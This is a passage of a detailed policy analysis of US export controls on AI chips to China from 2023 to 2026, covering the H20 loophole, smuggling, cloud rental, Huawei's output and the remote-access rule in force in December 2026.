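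That judgement lasted about three weeks. On 9 November, in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions*, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) wrote that they had thought the government had closed every conceivable loophole, but that "to our surprise" Nvidia had found another. Nvidia already had samples of the H20, which they calculated was more than 20 percent faster than the H100 at inference with large language models.

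The H20 can beat a chip with more than six times its processing power because the two measures in the rule do not include memory. For each piece of text a language model produces, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The processor often has to wait for them, so memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor, can matter more than how fast the chip calculates. The H20 has a memory bandwidth of 4 terabytes a second. The chip is much less useful for training, which depends more on calculation.

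On the panel, O'Laughlin had said that "the memory bandwidth restriction" would be the hardest part of the rule for Nvidia to get around, but the rule did not restrict memory bandwidth. He may have been thinking of performance density, which he had just discussed. Memory bandwidth was the feature that made the H20 valuable, and in 2025 IFP's *The H20 Problem* was still recommending that BIS add it to the test.

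Patel told Schneider that people were wrong to think inference could make do with worse chips, and that running GPT-4 took about 96 H100s at a time. He was right about how much inference matters, but he did not foresee that a chip with a low official score could be very good at it. O'Laughlin said that China's only viable solution was to make its own chips, but by 2025 China had roughly a million H20s, and the US government did not require licences for them until April of that year.

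### Buyers outside China

BIS also closed a simpler gap. Before October 2023, as Schneider noted on the panel, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary could buy the restricted chips. The new rules require a licence to export them anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. CSET describes this as the first time BIS had used the location of a headquarters in this way. BIS said it wanted to stop Chinese companies from setting up data centres abroad to train their models.

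BIS also extended the licence requirement from China and Macau to another 43 countries, mostly in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, because it feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. It would normally approve sales to the countries not under an arms embargo, unless the customer belonged to a company from an embargoed country. An Nvidia H100 could therefore go to a French company's data centre in Saudi Arabia, but probably not to one owned by Alibaba.

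Another measure covered Chinese chip designs made at foreign factories. The factory had to investigate further if a customer wanted a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor. CSET expected this to make evasion much harder. But BIS had to add a stricter rule in early 2025, after it emerged that Huawei had bought more than two million advanced processors from TSMC through shell companies.

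### What the panel still wanted closed

BIS restricted more types of chipmaking equipment and extended those controls to all countries under a US arms embargo. It also brought its list of deposition machines closer to Japan's. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023) notes that BIS separately added 13 Chinese firms involved in advanced chips to the Entity List.

The panel was most interested in the 1980i. O'Laughlin thought the text now covered it, but ASML at first said it did not, then later said it expected to lose at least 10 percent of its Chinese sales. Patel complained that ASML was stopping sales only to certain advanced factories and did not count SMIC among them. China accounted for 46 percent of ASML's sales in the third quarter of 2023, nearly twice Taiwan's share, and O'Laughlin believed ASML had rushed to ship the machines before the rules changed.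 A limit that depended on the factory also did not resolve O'Laughlin's original objection, since SMIC could buy a machine for older chips and use it for newer ones.

Schneider named two more gaps. The first was the servicing of foreign machines already in China. American staff had needed a licence to service machines at advanced factories since 2022, and the 2023 rules spelled out that this included maintenance and repair, so the gap was mainly work by non-American staff. The second was that Chinese companies, which could not buy the chips abroad, could still rent them through cloud services from Amazon or Google. BIS acknowledged the cloud problem and asked for comments on how to address it.

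He also proposed judging the equipment rules by whether sales of chipmaking machines to China fell in the following quarters. Sales dipped and then recovered.

### The verdict of December 2024

On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration issued another large set of controls, and Schneider discussed them with Allen and Patel the same day. In the first half of the conversation, Welch and Schneider's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires* (2024), Patel said China's share of the big toolmakers' sales had risen from about 30 percent to the high forties since 2022. Allen thought much of this was stockpiling. ASML's customers were buying machines faster than they could install them, and some of the orders were meant to cover 2025 to 2027.

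The new rules restricted high-bandwidth memory, which accounts for about half the cost of making an AI chip. They also applied US controls to foreign chipmaking machines that contained even one chip made with American equipment, but exempted machines shipped from Japan and the Netherlands. Allen thought the package was stronger than the October 2023 rules, but late and incomplete. He was baffled that BIS had stopped China from buying high-bandwidth memory abroad but left CXMT, the Chinese company most likely to make it, off the Entity List. According to Patel, CXMT relabelled its 17-nanometre memory as 18.5 nanometres when the memory broke the 18-nanometre limit.

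They also criticised how BIS decided which factories to list. Officials seemed to wait until one of Huawei's plants was producing advanced chips, but by then, Patel said, it would already have most of its machines. Allen compared this to a criminal trial, in which the accused is presumed innocent until proven guilty. He preferred the way governments handle security clearances, which they can withdraw on suspicion. His approach would work faster, but it would also restrict some factories that really do make older chips, and American and allied companies would lose sales to them.

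Schneider gave the new rules no more than a C+. He called the October 2022 rules excellent and said the October 2023 update had dealt effectively with the major loopholes, especially for GPUs. His assessment of the update was generous, since Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with it. Allen was more careful about equipment, saying that the controls had had some effect, because SMIC could not make as many 7-nanometre chips as it wanted.

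In the second half, ChinaTalk's *Trump’s Export Control Strategy*, Patel compared the policy to taking pieces out of a child's jigsaw puzzle, which the child can still finish with one piece missing but not with fifty. He said Washington had restricted a few technologies at a time and let the plans leak months ahead, which allowed China to stockpile each one and then put its engineers to work on a replacement. He wanted "a shotgun approach, not a scalpel", perhaps with the limit moved from 14 to 28 nanometres so that fewer machines could make chips on both sides of it. Allen thought countrywide controls had worked best and were the easiest for companies and allies to understand.

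Schneider added that partial controls might be worse than either extreme. If China could buy everything, its companies would have little reason to develop their own machines, and if it could buy almost nothing, it might give up and invest in something else. The existing rules gave China both a reason to try and enough foreign equipment to succeed.

### Did the controls build up China's industry?

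Others conclude from the same events that the United States should have restricted less. *Backfire*, a study by ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, argues that the controls on Huawei made it more innovative and cost American suppliers more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. Huawei developed its own operating system and slightly increased its share of the world market for telecoms equipment. But the study also shows that the controls badly hurt Huawei's phone business, whose share of the world market fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing and had recovered to only 4 percent by the end of 2024. Most of this evidence concerns the company-specific controls of 2019 and 2020.

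Paul Triolo, a partner at the advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, applied the argument to the October rules in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* in early 2026. He wrote that every Chinese factory cut off from foreign machines becomes a place where Chinese toolmakers can improve their own. He thinks this has gone furthest in memory chips, which do not need the most advanced lithography, and that the leading Chinese toolmakers now compete with American ones abroad.

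The memory maker YMTC is a good test of stricter controls, because it has faced much tighter ones than SMIC since December 2022. They worked at first, forcing YMTC to drop its plans for a 232-layer chip. Within a year, it was reportedly ready to restart advanced production with Dutch, Japanese and Chinese machines. By late 2024, Patel said, it was close to having a Chinese replacement for one of the hardest etching machines, because it had bought American ones in advance and could run the two side by side. This supports Triolo's account of what the controls led to and Patel's argument that giving notice weakened them.

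The October rules probably sped up an effort that was already under way, though it is harder to say how much of this would have happened anyway. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from 8.5 percent in 2020 to 25 percent in the first ten months of 2022, nearly all of it before the October rules. YMTC had assigned more than 800 people to replacing American suppliers, starting in 2019. Earlier American controls probably encouraged both, but Allen pointed out that China came to dominate solar power after foreign companies sold it all the equipment it wanted.

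Progress in toolmaking had not yet given China enough AI chips of its own. In September 2023 SemiAnalysis predicted that within two years Huawei and others would easily make chips as good as the A100 at SMIC, in large numbers. It was right about quality. By November 2023 several big Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend 910B, which SMIC made at 7 nanometres and which performed somewhere between the A100 and the H100. The prediction was less accurate about quantity. In 2025 Huawei was still relying on processors it had obtained from TSMC and a stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory, which IFP estimated would be enough for about a million of its newer 910C chips. In September 2025, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified the memory as the bottleneck. Triolo wrote a few months later that all of China's chipmakers had moved beyond the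 limits set in October 2022, but those limits applied to how advanced a chip could be, and by 2025 Huawei's main difficulty was making enough chips.

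## Whether the controls held back Chinese AI training

By 2025 Huawei could design competitive AI chips but struggled to make enough of them. How much that slowed Chinese AI depends on how much AI progress requires more chips, and on how many chips Chinese developers could get by other means. Lennart Heim and Chris Miller discussed both questions on ChinaTalk in February 2023.

### Why chips are the easiest input to control

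AI developers need data, algorithms and compute. In the interview that Welch and Schneider published, Heim pointed out that the first two are digital. A hacker can copy a secret dataset or code in seconds, and the owner still has it. A chip has limited capacity, so while one person is using all of it, nobody else can. Someone could break into a data centre and train a model there, but the owner would notice because the GPUs would be running at full capacity and the owner's jobs would stall. Chips also come from very few factories, so a government knows where to apply a control.

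The compute used in leading models was doubling every six months, so a country that kept its existing chips but could not buy new ones would quickly fall behind.

Heim cautioned Welch and Schneider that researchers had not settled which of the three inputs mattered most. A colleague at the research group Epoch had found that, in image recognition, better algorithms had contributed as much as extra compute. Larger models also needed much more data, which might run short. Heim justified concentrating on compute simply on the grounds that nobody can do AI without it, even if it is only one of the three inputs.

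Another weakness came up when Heim and Miller returned for ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, released in January 2025. Training a model may take tens of thousands of GPUs, but the finished model is a file of a few gigabytes or terabytes. A spy who steals it gets the result of all that computing, though running the model for millions of users still takes a lot of chips. Heim thought leaks of models and research ideas from American companies "completely" undermined the controls.

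### DeepSeek and the delayed effect

In February 2023 Nvidia was still selling chips to China that were almost as good as its best. Schneider predicted that "five years from now" chips that complied with the 2022 limits would have fallen too far behind, and that Chinese companies would then look for compute abroad.

By the end of 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model nearly as good as OpenAI's, which many people took as proof that the controls had failed. Heim disagreed, partly because the first version of the rules had let Nvidia sell the A800 and H800 for a year. DeepSeek had reportedly bought 20,000 A100s before the rules restricted them, and perhaps some H800s. Heim also thought people misunderstood how controls work, because they reduce the supply of chips over several years, and a country that already has enough for one large training run can still do it. Leading models then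 took about 20,000 chips to train, and he expected the gap to widen again if future models took millions.

DeepSeek's history supports the point about stockpiles. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also ran the investment firm High-Flyer. In 2023 interviews quoted in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he said the firm had gone from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019, and that it had "always aimed to deploy as much computational power as possible". High-Flyer later spent about $180 million on two data centres, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips.

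DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time. Epoch estimates that China legally bought about 116,000 H800s, which together could do that much work in about a day. So V3 shows that a good laboratory needed only a small fraction of the compute sold under the 2022 rules. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the 2023 rules, which stopped sales of the H800.

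Heim expected the shortage to affect running models for users first. New "reasoning" models produce much more text before they answer, so a request that once occupied a GPU for one second might now occupy it for ten. Dylan Patel had made a related argument in October 2023, saying in the panel transcript from Pagoda Capital News that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 20,000 GPUs, while Microsoft would need hundreds of thousands to run its Copilot assistant. Heim added that a company with fewer chips can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments, so it learns less, earns less, and has less to spend on the next model.

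Miller was not sure that China was short of chips. GPUs reportedly cost less to rent there than in the United States, and large Chinese companies other than ByteDance had not raised their spending on AI infrastructure as American companies had. He wondered whether the Chinese companies doubted the demand for AI, feared that a chatbot would say something sensitive about Xi Jinping, or were still cautious after Beijing's crackdown on technology companies. If so, part of China's compute gap at the end of 2024 had little to do with export controls.

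### Cocaine and data centres

Schneider doubted in 2023 that the United States could keep chips out of China. He argued that Nvidia would sell millions of them and that a government could surely divert some to a server farm in Guizhou, since smugglers get cocaine into every country. Miller thought this was the wrong comparison, because cocaine goes to a million consumers, whereas the chips might end up in a hundred buildings visible from space. "A thousand chips do not make a data center," he said, and neither do 10,000. Schneider replied that the chips could pass through thousands of hands on the way. Miller still thought that so few final customers made the trade easier to trace.

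Smuggling seems to have become a large business only after BIS closed the legal route. Allen told Congress in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023, but big H100 operations were under way by early 2024. Journalists at The Information found eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Some smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines to fool inspectors.

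In August 2025 ChinaTalk interviewed Steve Burke, editor of the hardware review channel Gamers Nexus, who had followed the trade in banned GPUs from start to finish for a three-hour documentary. He found his first sellers by searching Alibaba for the names of banned GPUs. He met a man who bought cards through Craigslist in the United States and took them to China, and a trader who did not know which cards the US had banned. A repair shop kept restricted chips in use by replacing parts that cost a few cents. None of the people in China was breaking Chinese law. Most of the operations he filmed were small, but at a testing firm in Taiwan he also saw several of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell server systems and was told they were going to China.

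Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most careful estimate of the total smuggled compute. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by their peak speed on 8-bit numbers. Public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch then allowed for false allegations and undetected cases, made a separate estimate from the number of dealers in China, and combined the two estimates. The result was 660,000, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch's central guess was about a quarter, based partly on comparisons with tax evasion and corporate fraud.

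Schneider was right that China could get enough smuggled chips to matter. Miller was partly right about the pattern of smuggling, because two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the compute in Epoch's list. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and reporters found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Large cases are easier to find, so the list exaggerates how concentrated the smuggling was. These cases also took a long time to stop. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but Nvidia did not put the company on its "no sell" list until June 2025.

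### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. Heim pointed out in 2023 that someone in China could train a model on chips in Arizona. Schneider added that the rules let Chinese companies without close military ties use server farms in Singapore. At the time, most of these companies preferred their own data centres, partly to keep their data private, and they still had A100s. Heim expected this to change within five years as those chips aged.

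In the spring of 2026, the analyst Aqib Zakaria tried to count every source of Chinese compute for ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* Rented chips were the largest source in his count.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
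| Sold by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Much of the rented compute was in South-East Asia, including a large cluster that Oracle built for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. This matches Schneider's forecast that Chinese companies would go abroad, though the October 2023 rules sped up the move by banning the H800.

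Zakaria doubted that Chinese laboratories could train large models on these chips, because of the delay in a long-distance connection. That seems mistaken, because during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, and only instructions, data and results have to travel over the long-distance connection. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad, which Miller mentioned in 2023, are probably a bigger obstacle. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of having been trained on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, and the export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens thinks this may have happened in data centres outside China.

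### How far behind is China?

Zakaria's total was about an eighth of the world's AI compute, which Epoch put at 20 million H100-equivalents. The next day ChinaTalk published a separate estimate by Nick Corvino, who added up the compute that Chinese AI services and laboratories needed. He also got 2.8 million, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because his figure depends heavily on an assumption about chip use. The work he could identify needed only about 558,000 H100-equivalents, and he scaled this up by assuming that a fifth of all the chips China owned were busy at any moment. A share of 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and 30 percent would give 1.9 million.

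Patel had said that serving models took more chips than training them and required equally advanced ones. Corvino's breakdown supports the first claim, since he estimated that China needed about 431,000 H100-equivalents for inference and 128,000 for training. But he thought that training, rather than inference, needed China's best chips, such as H800s and smuggled Blackwells.

In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in October 2025, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden, compared what American and Chinese chipmakers could produce. Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, was on paper slightly worse than the three-year-old H100, and Huawei planned nothing better until the end of 2027. Nvidia planned to release a chip that year with 26 times the performance of Huawei's.

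The difference in the number of chips was just as large. The Commerce Department thought Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, and a Bloomberg report implied 300,000. Nvidia was making about 5 million, each five or six times as powerful. On those figures, Nvidia produced 80 to 150 times as much computing power. McGuire calculated that Huawei would have to make about 200 million chips to match Nvidia in 2027. Even with fairly generous assumptions about defects, that would take 11 million wafers a year, when TSMC's entire output was 17 million.

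McGuire had helped to design the controls, so he had a reason to think well of them, but his conclusion would hold even if the numbers were far off. Some of the numbers may well be too low. Zakaria's count includes 1.25 million Huawei chips since early 2024, although many contained processors that TSMC had made before that supply was cut off. The Epoch AI analysis of Huawei's supply in 2025 adds that Huawei's chips were often defective and spread among many developers, which makes a very large training run harder.

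The controls have limited China's chip production much more than the compute it can use for training. Chinese developers had access to perhaps an eighth of the world's compute because China could buy, smuggle and rent chips as well as make them.

In late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the best that American companies had released. If compute were all that mattered, the gap should have been larger. The rest of the world had about six times as much compute as China, and at the doubling rate Heim gave in 2023, a sixfold difference corresponds to a lag of more than a year. The comparison is crude, because individual companies train models and a country's compute can be badly divided among them. Still, it suggests Chinese laboratories made up for part of the shortage with better algorithms, by copying ideas, or by concentrating their best chips on training. If they did use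 banned Blackwells, their progress is also evidence of leaks in the controls, and shows little about how they would have done on Huawei chips alone.

### Whether to sell the H20 and H200

While the US government tried to stop smuggling, it was also deciding how much companies could legally sell to China. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher describes how it halted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. McGuire thought that either Beijing was bargaining for better chips, since it still seemed to want Blackwells, or its leaders had overestimated Huawei.

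BIS began considering exports of the more powerful H200 case by case in January 2026. Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had agreed that the chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to approve sales faster. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that very few of the chips had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

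Huang's argument for sales was partly commercial. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* recounts that he also said China already had enough compute to build leading models, because it could use several times as many weaker chips in parallel. If he is right, a ban costs American companies money and achieves little. Some people also favored sales as a way to keep China dependent on American technology, an argument Reva Goujon and CNAS had already made about the October 2022 rules.

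McGuire replied to the argument about dependence that Beijing could guarantee a buyer for every chip Huawei made and still let in Nvidia's. Sales would then add to China's compute without taking any customers from Huawei. He also complained that once Washington allowed chips only slightly better than China's best, American companies had a reason to exaggerate how good Chinese chips were. IFP opposed sales of a stronger chip, the B30A, which had more than 12 times the power of the H20. It argued that the sales could let Chinese laboratories build supercomputers as powerful as American ones at a similar cost, and might leave fewer chips for other customers.

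Beijing's refusal of most H200 deliveries in 2026 supports McGuire. The Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing wanted to build demand for Chinese chips. A seller can't make a country dependent on its chips if the government there controls how many the country buys. But the refusal also meant the sales gave China far less compute than critics had feared.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter and had stopped shipping them, although it still had US approval (Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed.

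### The rules in force in December 2026

The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. A company can apply to sell the H200 and similar chips, but Nvidia is no longer shipping them.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main change, a rule on renting that took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Compute is significant if its total processing performance is above 12 million, or roughly 750 H100s. BIS counts linked data centres together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work among several buildings. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit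 have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

BIS also now requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts many American-owned buyers. It formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration never enforced.

The investment bank Jefferies thinks the new rule could cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data centre sales next year, which gives some idea of how much Chinese companies were renting. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the chip consultancy has already tracked $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business. It expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China, where it estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have already arrived.

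Schneider told Burke in 2025 that Heim had argued for letting Chinese companies rent advanced chips in places like Malaysia, if they were going to have such chips at all. Heim's reasoning was that Washington could see more of what the companies were doing there and could cut them off in a crisis.
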